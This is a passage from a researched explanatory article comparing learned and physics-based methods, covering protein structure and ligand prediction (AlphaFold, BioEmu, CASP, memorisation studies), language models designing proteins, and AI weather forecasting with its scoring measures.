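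The two results fit together if the learned function is accurate near the correct structure and unreliable elsewhere. Ranking decoys depends mostly on the region near the correct structure, while a folding path runs through loose, half-formed shapes that rarely appear in the Protein Data Bank. Outeiral and colleagues suggest that the predictors may describe the region near the correct structure well. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a later study of how the protein LC8 binds to flexible partners, found that AlphaFold's scores tracked measured binding strengths. It likewise concluded that AlphaFold's learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima.

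### BioEmu

One way to improve a predictor's handling of shapes far from a protein's usual structure is to train it on examples of them. Lewis, Hempel and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with BioEmu, described in *Science* in 2025. BioEmu takes a single protein sequence, processes it with AlphaFold 2's Evoformer, and then uses a diffusion model to generate many structures, in proportions that should match how often the protein takes each shape. The team trained it on predicted structures, more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulations (about 200 times the longest 2011 Anton run), and hundreds of thousands of laboratory measurements of protein stability.

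The proportions give an estimate of stability:

stability = RT ln(share folded ÷ share unfolded)

If 95 of every 100 generated structures are folded, the protein is about 1.8 kcal/mol more stable folded than unfolded. BioEmu's typical error is about 1 kcal/mol, which counts as chemical accuracy. With an error of that size, the true share of folded molecules in this example could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

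BioEmu can produce thousands of independent structures an hour on one graphics processor, far faster than a simulation could. Unlike a simulation, it produces them in no particular order, so they do not show how the protein gets from one to another or how long that takes. BioEmu also inherits any errors in the force fields behind its training simulations, and it models single protein chains without the molecules they bind to. Simulation has returned as a source of training data for shapes that crystallographers seldom capture.

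### The data behind the learned route

Lindorff-Larsen's team needed a force field and a very fast computer but not a library of solved structures, which AlphaFold 2 could not have existed without. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on structures that the Protein Data Bank, opened in 1971, had released by 30 April 2018. Jumper and colleagues put the total at around 100,000 different proteins, which comes to 50,000 years of labour even at six months of work each. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) also credits decades of experiments as the foundation for DeepMind's work.

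AlphaFold 2 also depended on protein sequences. Its largest database contained 2.2 billion of them, many from soil and seawater samples, grouped into 66 million families. DeepMind reran it on the CASP proteins with less data to test how much the sequences mattered. Removing the largest database lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points, removing a similar one called MGnify lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, presumably because their relatives were in no other database.

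DeepMind expanded the supply of structures by using a trained network to predict about 350,000 more. It kept the parts the network was confident about and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of real and predicted structures, three-quarters of them predicted. This raised accuracy considerably. But the first network had to learn from real structures, and Jumper and colleagues say the design reaches high accuracy with those alone.

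Simulation also used experimental data, to fit and choose force fields, but far less of it than AlphaFold did. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) notes that experimental structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins. That was enough because proteins reuse the same local patterns and folds, so a network could learn from the solved ones how to predict the rest. A field with few solved cases, or with cases that have little in common, may not be able to repeat AlphaFold's success by learning from data.

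### General-purpose models

DeepMind has since moved most of its AlphaFold researchers to other work. The Financial Times reported on 29 July 2026 that the company had disbanded the team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that almost a quarter of the researchers had left the company. Others had moved to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, or to other projects, some of them built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. Jumper had announced in June that he was joining Anthropic.

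John Moult, CASP's co-founder, was not surprised. He told Scientific American that DeepMind had chosen a problem on which it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded, and that "they did it". But DeepMind's goal was narrower than the field's, and Moult added that many related problems remain open.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports tests of general-purpose language models using only written reasoning and ordinary programming tools. The models did well at designing proteins but badly at predicting the structures of existing ones.

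| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given structural feature (share of designs that met the criteria) | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Work out how a small molecule sits in a protein (accuracy) | About 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a complete structure from its sequence (average TM-score) | 0.26 (GPT-6.2), 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

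IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需"外援"即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* gives the figures for the first two tasks and, for the third, the scores of the internal model and ESMFold2. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives the score for GPT-6.2, as well as 0.16 for the older GPT-5.6. Since random pairs of structures score about 0.17, GPT-5.6 did no better than chance. The internal model scored well above chance, but its average is below 0.5, the score at which two structures usually share a fold. That average is close to the 0.41 that AlphaFold 2 scored without an alignment, though on different proteins.

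OpenAI and its partner Onava made laboratory tests of 322 small proteins meant to attach to five medically important targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of them, or 10.9%, attached, including 18 for one target and only 1 for another. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialised program proposed the sequences and others helped to choose the candidates. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion reported higher success rates, which depend partly on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing.

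Design may suit these models better than prediction because it has many right answers. A designer can choose a simple, regular shape and needs only a few successes, since laboratory tests will identify the failures. A predictor has to find the one structure that a natural sequence takes, however irregular. A success rate of 11% can therefore be useful in design, but a predictor that was right 11% of the time would help little if its users could not tell which predictions to trust.

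It is less clear how the models do it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the biological data in their training, so outsiders can't easily separate reasoning from memory. A further experiment provides some evidence against pure recall. GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing binding proteins, and of the 123 that attached to their targets, 38 matched the original sequence at only 30 to 50% of positions. Still, UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists doubt how far language models have learned the underlying patterns of protein biology.

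OpenAI deliberately withheld specialised programs in its computational tests, but in ordinary use a general-purpose model can run them. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, had two Claude models plan and carry out binder-design campaigns against 16 targets using existing structure-prediction and design tools, and no human took part in the design decisions. A model that scores 0.38 by itself could return ESMFold2's answer if it had access to that program, so anyone who claims that the model can or can't predict protein structures has to specify which tools it may use.

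## What blind tests and unfamiliar cases show

A simulation with accurate physics should work as well on an unfamiliar protein as on a familiar one. A program that learned from known structures may do much worse on molecules unlike its training examples, and its average score won't reflect this if most test cases are familiar. CASP's records show how well such programs do on each kind of task, but they show less about unfamiliar cases, because an unpublished structure can still closely resemble a published one. Other researchers have therefore built tests that sort cases by similarity to known structures, or that alter molecules so that recalling a known structure gives the wrong answer.

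### AlphaFold 2's margin in 2020

In 2018 the first AlphaFold produced the best model for about a third of CASP's targets. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi gives the spread of errors behind its median GDT_TS of 92.4:

| Share of predictions | RMSD of the alpha carbons | RMSD of all atoms, including side chains |
|---|---|---|
| Best 25% | Below 1.0 Å | Below 1.5 Å |
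| Best 50% | Below 1.6 Å | Below 2.1 Å |
| Best 75% | Below 2.5 Å | Below 3.0 Å |

The next-best group's median error for alpha carbons was roughly 4 Å. In the most extreme cases, that group scored about 20 on GDT_TS, no better than a random prediction, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. The organisers rated the 2020 targets as harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets can't explain the result.

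Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two were for proteins that may have been flexible, and whose reference structures came from NMR. The other three were for chains that belong to complexes. These results suggest that flexible proteins and complexes were harder to predict.

### Complexes

By 2022 DeepMind had released a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, and most of the leading groups built on it. CASP's assessors put the success rate for overall shape and interface contacts at 90%, up from 31% in 2020. CAPRI's assessors, who use stricter classes, found high-quality models for about 40% of their targets, up from 8%. Both results show a very large gain, but they support different answers to whether the task was solved.

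In 2024 the best models of 40 complexes had a median interface contact score (ICS) of about 0.8. This was slightly higher than in 2022, although the targets may have been slightly easier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues had no data on the measurement ceiling but think it is probably higher than 0.8.

A biologist who runs a single program should expect a lower score, because no group had the best model for every target. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares several programs on 18 complexes from the 2024 round. AlphaFold 3's most confident models averaged 0.51 on both ICS and DockQ. ESMFold2, a newer program, averaged 0.50 on ICS and 0.45 on DockQ, and an extended version of it averaged 0.51 and 0.49. These 18 complexes may have been unusually hard, but neither version of ESMFold2 outscored AlphaFold 3 on them.

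CASP also made the 2024 test more realistic by initially withholding how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Many groups worked out the right numbers for about 70% of the targets, usually by looking at related complexes. This method works only if someone has already determined the structure of a related complex.

### Why hybrids did best on antibodies and RNA

The structures of antibodies bound to their targets are harder to predict than those of most complexes. When two proteins have evolved together, a sequence alignment often shows matching mutations where they touch. An antibody develops within one animal in weeks, so the alignment has no such pattern. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two remedies. Researchers can generate a very large number of candidate structures and hope that some are right, or they can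 use a network that relies less on the alignment, such as AlphaFold 3.

The most successful group in 2024, led by Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda, combined the first remedy with a physics-based docking program, which places one molecule against another in many positions and scores how well they fit. The group then used several versions of AlphaFold to generate more models and refine them. Some models were impressive, including one of a llama antibody fragment attached to human haemoglobin, but the group scored poorly on three of the eight targets in this category.

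RNA is a chain molecule like protein but has different building blocks. The 2024 round had 42 RNA targets. For those without a related known structure to use as a template, almost all predictions were poor, and the best learned programs did no better than traditional ones. Contestants usually predicted the standard base pairs, which form RNA's double helices, but often missed the unusual pairs that help hold the rest of the molecule in shape. For one typical target, the best model contained none of the six unusual pairs in the experimental structure and added one that was not there.

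The main reason is probably a shortage of examples. In 2024 the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures. The best group, Vfold, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3. According to CASP, some people had nevertheless already claimed that deep learning had solved the structures of nucleic acids (RNA and DNA).

In both categories, learned programs lacked information that they had for ordinary proteins: matching mutations across the interface for antibodies, and a large library of solved structures for RNA. Physics-based methods can generate plausible arrangements without either. This fits Roney and Ovchinnikov's finding that AlphaFold 2 could identify good structures that it could not find without an alignment. A roughly correct starting position from docking makes the network's task much easier. The CASP results don't prove this explanation, though, because the Kozakov–Vajda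 group also generated far more models than usual. Separating the two effects would require running the same number of models without the docking step.

More recent learned models have improved on antibodies without using docking. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports that NovaAtom-Lite, a model from Geodesic Intelligence, succeeded on 79% of antibody cases, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. Generating more candidates still raises its success rate.

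### Proteins with several shapes, and drug molecules

The 2024 round included ten targets that take two or more distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but contestants predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one of them, a barrel-shaped protein whose strands bend inwards to touch a bound molecule. Even then, the Protein Data Bank contained distant relatives of that protein in the same state.

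In another task, groups had to predict the whole range of positions taken by a flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with an estimate of how common each one was. The organisers compared these with two kinds of measurement, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both. The models that best fitted one kind did not rank highly on the other, so the measurements, or the way the assessors compared them with the predictions, may be part of the problem.

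For drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 did better than any contestant. At least one group submitted an accurate model for most targets, so those targets could be predicted even where other groups failed. But all four sets of molecules came from drug companies refining compounds against well-known proteins, and the Protein Data Bank already held similar complexes. Predictions of binding strength were much worse and fell well short of the ceiling set by measurement error.

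### The 2026 round

For its seventeenth round, CASP concentrated on tasks that machine-learning programs had done badly: immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins with several shapes, and difficult proteins such as very large ones. The organisers told experimenters that a molecule was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could model it well, and asked for molecules it modelled poorly.

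Experimenters had supplied about 1,300 targets over the previous sixteen rounds. According to the version of the appeal published by PDBj, the Japanese branch of the Protein Data Bank, the narrower focus made it harder to collect good sets of targets. At one point in the season, CASP (2026) listed 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, although it had no RNA category before 2022.

This choice makes the round more useful for finding weaknesses but harder to compare with earlier rounds. The rule of thumb may also exaggerate progress since AlphaFold 3. If experimenters pick molecules because AlphaFold 3 fails on them, another program of equal overall ability will tend to do better on that set, because some of its failures will be on other molecules.

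Mao and Yang report that the team from Nankai University and Tianjin that came first for single chains also ranked first at the Rome conference for immune complexes and for complexes overall. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from their models. First place in immune complexes is a good sign for this approach, since single programs have struggled there. But a ranking can't show whether immune complexes are close to solved or whether every group still did badly.

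### A secret target can still be familiar

CASP's secrecy stops contestants from looking up the answer, but a program may still have learned the structure of a very similar molecule. *Calpha* (2026) checks how much this matters using 200 protein chains whose structures the Protein Data Bank released in January and February 2025. Retrieving the nearest structure from the training data gave an average TM-score of 0.844, far above the 0.5 that usually indicates a shared fold. A model could therefore do well on this set without being able to predict anything new.

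A headline score can depend heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases. A program that succeeds on 85% of familiar cases and 35% of unfamiliar ones would score about 79% on a test in which 87% of the cases are familiar. It would score 60% if only half were familiar.

These percentages for the program are invented, but the 87% comes from a real test. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) note in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 Å on PoseBusters, a popular benchmark. By one measure of similarity, 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters had a close match in the training data.

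### Sorting cases by similarity

That measure comes from Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, as most drugs do, and co-folding means predicting the protein and its ligand together. Škrinjar's team assembled 2,600 complexes that the Protein Data Bank had released after 30 September 2021, when the training data of four co-folding programs ended. They called the collection Runs N' Poses. For each complex they searched the training data for the closest match, using

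similarity = share of the binding pocket in common × overlap between the ligands

The overlap measures how well the two ligands match in the space they fill and the positions of their chemical features. If a training complex shares 80% of the pocket and its ligand overlaps by 50%, the similarity is 40 on a scale of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's RMSD was below 2 Å and the distances between ligand and protein had an lDDT above 0.8.

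AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 all did much better on complexes similar to their training data. Škrinjar and colleagues checked several other possible causes:

- **Harder chemistry.** The unfamiliar complexes might have been harder to predict by any method. But when the team gave a conventional docking program the true shape of the pocket, it did about equally well at every level of similarity.
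- **A badly predicted protein.** The programs usually found the right pocket, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the pocket's shape well in 92% of cases. Most errors lay in how the ligand sat inside it.
- **A few large families.** The collection included 171 complexes of one coronavirus enzyme. Keeping only one complex from each group of similar ones left the pattern unchanged.
- **Poor selection.** Each program generated 25 models per complex. Even the best of the 25, chosen with knowledge of the answer, showed the same dependence on similarity.

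They also tried copying the ligand's position from the closest training complex and adjusting it slightly to avoid collisions. On familiar complexes, this method's success rate came close to AlphaFold 3's when they judged by RMSD alone. The method had an unfair advantage, because they needed the true structure to identify the closest match. Still, the result shows that a program could get many of these cases right by doing little more than storing training examples and retrieving the relevant one.

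More data of the same kind may not be enough to fix this. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more Protein Data Bank entries than Boltz-1. That made more of the test cases familiar, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on those that remained unfamiliar. The programs did better on unfamiliar complexes if the ligand, or a very similar one, appeared more than 100 times in the training data in various pockets, so the variety of the data may matter more than the quantity.

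Škrinjar and colleagues accept that AlphaFold 2, by drawing on billions of sequences, generalised to single proteins with no known relatives among solved structures. An alignment of related sequences gives it evidence about the particular protein. Co-folding programs, by contrast, have no similar source of information about how a new ligand will bind.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) identifies a gap in the argument that co-folding programs memorise. Runs N' Poses compares each ligand's experimental position with the training data, once per complex, but doesn't compare the positions that a program predicts. When a program fails on an unfamiliar ligand, it may have copied a position from the training data or made a new mistake. To distinguish the two, the 2026 paper applies the similarity measure to the predicted positions. Alone, Runs N' Poses is strong evidence that the programs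 generalise poorly, but weaker evidence that copying is the reason.

### Removing the reason to bind

Masters and colleagues tested the programs' physics by altering proteins so that their ligands should no longer bind. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells. They changed every residue in its binding site in three ways:

- To glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes almost all the contacts that hold ATP in place.
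- To phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid, which fills the pocket.
- To amino acids with very different properties, which changes both the pocket's shape and its chemistry.

The glycine version lacked several positively charged residues that normally anchor ATP, which carries a strong negative charge. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom still put the ATP in roughly its usual position. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, some programs shifted the ATP, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom left it entirely inside. Several predictions had atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways. CDK2 was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the experiment on another enzyme, MEK1, using a complex that was not in the training data. Three of the four programs kept the ligand almost exactly where it had been.

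They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after the changes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly before the changes, and 42% to 52% were still in that position afterwards, so a high confidence score did little to rule out this error.

There are some reasons to discount the result. A co-folding program has to put the ligand somewhere, so only its confidence score can indicate that the ligand might not bind. The altered proteins are also very unlike natural ones, and their alignments still contain natural relatives with intact binding sites. Masters and colleagues inferred from chemical principles that binding should fail, without measuring it for each altered protein, though that inference is hard to dispute when eleven bulky side chains occupy the space where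 the ligand would go.

The programs do respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues blocked a sugar's hydrogen bonds by adding methyl groups one at a time, Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket at once, and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually. But *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predicted structures often stayed the same when mutations in the protein should have changed them. A chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will make a virus resistant to a drug shouldn't rely on such a program alone.

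### Proteins that switch folds

A few proteins have two quite different folds and switch between them in response to conditions in the cell. They make a good test because a program that gives one answer per sequence can't get both folds right. Much of the work on them comes from Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 models from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The success rate was only 35%, even for proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, and they concluded that AlphaFold had memorised some of the folds it got right.

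Schafer and Porter (2024) looked for more direct evidence in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*. They tested CFold, which has AlphaFold 2's network design but was trained on a smaller set of structures, on eight fold switchers from six families. If AlphaFold 2 had predicted their second folds by applying general principles, CFold should have been able to predict them too. Schafer and Porter concluded that AlphaFold 2 owed its successes to its training data. In the journal version, they limited the claim to "some" fold-switched structures.

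Researchers disagree about how AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of fold-switching proteins. Some think it combines evolutionary evidence with a learned energy function, while others think it relies on sophisticated pattern recognition. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* describes both views and favors pattern recognition. The review *Fold-switching proteins* notes that the programs miss the second fold even when the alignment clearly contains evidence for it.

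That counts against the idea that AlphaFold works out every structure from evolutionary evidence, but it doesn't prove memorisation. DeepMind trained the network to return one structure for each example, so training did little to teach it to use evidence for a second one. Newer programs have the same weakness. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* says that deep learning models, including AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, readily predict the main shape but often struggle with others.

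### Evidence that the programs can generalise

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply to the charge of memorisation in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They were developing drugs against Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, and had unpublished crystal structures of 551 ligands bound to it. Of these, 489 were good enough to use as references.

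| Program | Ligands placed within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | About 70% |
| Chai-1 | About 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (conventional docking) | 40% |

AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a ligand had no meaningful correlation with how similar that ligand was to its closest match in the training data, by either of two measures of chemical similarity. Some of the model's most accurate predictions were for ligands with no close match.

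This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared where and how the ligands sat in the pocket. Two molecules with different structures can make the same contacts, and many of the Mac1 ligands did. Public databases also held up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures before the programs' training cutoffs. The programs may therefore have learned how ligands usually bind to Mac1 and applied this to new molecules. That generalisation is useful, but it doesn't show that the programs could do as well on an unfamiliar protein.

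*MIRAGE* (2026) supports this interpretation with a test of binding strength that sorts cases by how familiar the protein's family is and how similar the ligand is to known ones. Accuracy depended on the family's familiarity but not on the ligand's similarity. For unfamiliar families, the program Nesso-1 even did somewhat better with new ligands than with familiar ones, although the margin of error was wide.

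The programs also missed changes in the protein's shape. In 20 of the Mac1 structures, the ligand had moved a loop by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. It correctly predicted a smaller change in 4 of 19 cases, and wrongly predicted the same change in 8 others. Kim and colleagues conclude that the programs learn common patterns of interaction rather than the deeper physics.

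This may be enough for many chemists, who spend much of their time modifying a known compound to fit a known protein. It is less useful to someone starting work on a new protein. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* compares a wider range of programs and also finds that co-folding generally beats docking but has trouble with new ways of binding.

The OpenBind project aims to provide more varied examples by determining 500,000 structures of proteins with bound ligands within five years. In August it released an open model and 717 new structures for testing (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). If programs trained on the larger collection still fail on unfamiliar pockets, a shortage of data will be a less likely explanation.

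General-purpose AI models also depend on known cases. Zheng (2026) reports in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents, which write and run their own programs, predict structures reasonably well when they can search databases of sequences and structures. Their accuracy drops sharply without the databases, and they are barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

### How the tasks compare

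Programs do best when they can find evidence about the particular molecule beyond similar solved structures. An alignment often provides this evidence for a single protein, but programs have much less of it for a new ligand or a piece of RNA. Results in the table are from CASP's 2024 round unless otherwise noted. The single-chain figure comes from CASP's *groups analysis*.

| Task | Score | Measurement ceiling | Dependence on similar known cases |
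|---|---|---|---|
| Single chains | Average GDT_TS of 87.6 for the best group | Roughly 90 to 95 | Low if there are enough related sequences |
| Complexes | Median ICS of about 0.8 for the best models | Unknown, probably above 0.8 | Moderate; related complexes help to show how many chains there are |
| Antibodies with their targets | Poor on 3 of 8 targets for the best group | Unknown | High for AlphaFold-type methods, since the alignment says little about the interface |
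| RNA | Almost always poor without a template | Unknown | Very high |
| Alternative shapes | One new shape predicted accurately, from ten targets | Unknown | High; all five partial successes had partial templates |
| Position of a drug-like molecule | Median error just over 1 Å (AlphaFold 3) | Unknown | High in Runs N' Poses; new ligands cause less trouble if the protein is familiar |
| Binding strength | Rank correlation of 0.42 | About 0.73, if measurements are off by a factor of 3 | Depends on the protein family in *MIRAGE*, not on the ligand |

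## Weather forecasting as a second case

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has tracked the skill of its forecasts since 1981, thirteen years before the first CASP. Forecasters have still not agreed how accurate forecasts must be for their task to be done. They report how many days ahead a forecast stays useful, or how much better one system is than another. Learned models now beat ECMWF's physics-based model on most of these measures, though people still dispute how well they handle extreme weather.

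### How physics-based forecasts work

Numerical weather prediction, like molecular dynamics, uses physical equations to simulate a system in short time steps. It starts from the present state of the atmosphere, which consists of the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid that covers the globe at many heights. In ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), neighbouring points are about 9 km apart. Clouds are often smaller than that, so the model represents their effects with approximate formulas.

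Nobody measures the weather at every grid point. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre fills the gaps by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. The result, called an analysis, is the starting state for the next forecast. Meteorologists also often treat later analyses as the truth when they score forecasts, even though an analysis is partly the output of a model.

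Because the analysis contains errors, ECMWF also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states and small random changes to the physics. If 15 of the 50 predict rain, the chance of rain is about 30%.

### Three ways to score a forecast

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) has the same formula as the RMSD of a protein structure, with errors in degrees or metres per second instead of ångströms.

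The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether a forecast puts unusual weather in the right places. If f is the forecast at a grid point, o the analysis and c the long-term average for that place and date, then

ACC = Σ(f − c)(o − c) / √[Σ(f − c)² × Σ(o − c)²]

A perfect forecast has an anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0. Forecasters usually calculate the ACC for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up, because the pattern of highs and lows there steers much of the weather below. They customarily treat 0.6 as the minimum score for a useful forecast.

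The formula gives some support to that custom. If the forecast's departures from average are typically as large as the real ones, s, then

RMSE = s√[2(1 − ACC)]

At an ACC of 0.5, the error is s, the same as from always forecasting the average for the date. At 0.6 it is 0.89s, so a forecast at the customary limit is only slightly better than no forecast. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) track the day on which the ACC drops below a stricter limit of 0.8, where the error is 0.63s.

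The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for ensembles:

CRPS = ∫[F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or lower. H(x) is 0 when x is below the observed value and 1 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and for a forecast that gives only one value, it equals the size of the error.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 20 °C or 24 °C. An ensemble split evenly between the two gets a CRPS of 1 whichever happens, while a single forecast of 22 °C gets 2. But 22 °C is the best single forecast by RMSE, because its squared error is always 4, while that of a 24 °C forecast averages 8. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore tends to predict a value near the middle, as a structure predictor does with a side chain that could point either way.

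### A day per decade, and the limit set by chaos

For several decades the range of useful forecasts has grown by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast today is roughly as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Large errors have also become rarer. Haiden and colleagues count an ensemble forecast of surface temperature as badly wrong if its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) exceeds 5 °C, and the share of such forecasts has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years.

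This growth can't continue forever. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny errors in the starting state can grow until the forecast is useless. If errors of every size doubled every two days, halving the initial error would always extend the forecast by two days. But errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. Each improvement in fine detail therefore adds less time than the one before, and the total stays finite. Estimates of the limit for day-to-day weather outside the tropics are usually about two weeks.

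This limit comes from the atmosphere itself and would remain even with perfect reference data, unlike the measurement ceiling for protein structures. It applies to forecasts of the weather on a particular day, and forecasts of weekly averages can keep some skill for longer. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes an experimental learned model that ECMWF uses to forecast up to six weeks ahead.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

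Most learned models get their training data from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* explains that such a reconstruction, called a reanalysis, combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. Engineers train a neural network to take the state of the atmosphere at one time and predict its state six or twelve hours later. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own output as the next input.

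Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind introduced a model of this kind in *GraphCast*. The model produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the best physics-based single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time.

In 2024 Google DeepMind followed GraphCast with GenCast, a diffusion model that generates an ensemble of 50 or more forecasts instead of GraphCast's single best estimate (Google DeepMind, 2024). It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes, and Scimex reports that it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Such percentages show how consistently one system beats another but not by how much, because a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

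Physics-based models supplied the training data for these systems and usually supply the starting state for each new forecast. The US weather agency NOAA now uses its own learned models in operational forecasting. In Jacobs's *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, NOAA's Daryl Kleist attributes much of their gain in skill to training on analysis data, most of which came from older physics-based systems. The success of learned models is therefore poor evidence that forecasters could have done without the physics.

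A learned model can also pick up a relationship that is useful in training but physically wrong. ECMWF (2026) reports that its learned model began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system. The model had learned a false link from soil moisture to rain, and an upgrade to the IFS had changed the soil moisture in the starting data. ECMWF corrected the data and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores.

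Researchers are now trying to remove the dependence on analyses. ECMWF has begun real-time runs of AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations. A related model reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, although at coarse resolution and with hurricanes that were too weak. But ECMWF expects ERA5 and its successor to remain the main source of training data.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

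ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, compares both with the IFS. The figure for the upper atmosphere comes from Haiden and colleagues.

| What the forecast covers | AIFS compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Most variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
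| Rain and snow | About 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time |
| Large-scale patterns in the upper atmosphere | About a third of a day ahead |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially more accurate |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Generally less accurate, with storms too weak |

At the usual rate of one day per decade, a gain of a third of a day equals a little over three years of progress. AlphaFold 2 made a much larger jump in 2020. The reduction in computing power is more dramatic than the gain in forecasting, since NOAA's main learned model uses 0.3% as much as the physics-based model it accompanies.

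Haiden and colleagues point out that the learned models' lead also tends to shrink unless engineers retrain them on recent analyses. ECMWF released a second version of AIFS in 2026. It reports that it trained the new ensemble version first on ERA5 and then on operational analyses up to 2024, and that the new single-forecast version predicts waves and snow cover better than the latest IFS.

### Record heat, cold and wind

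Average scores are a poor guide to how well a model forecasts the rarest events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for weather outside the training record. For each land grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 data, they counted 162,751 cases that broke the heat records, 32,991 that broke the cold records and 53,345 that broke the wind records. One heatwave can account for thousands of cases, so the number of independent events is far smaller.

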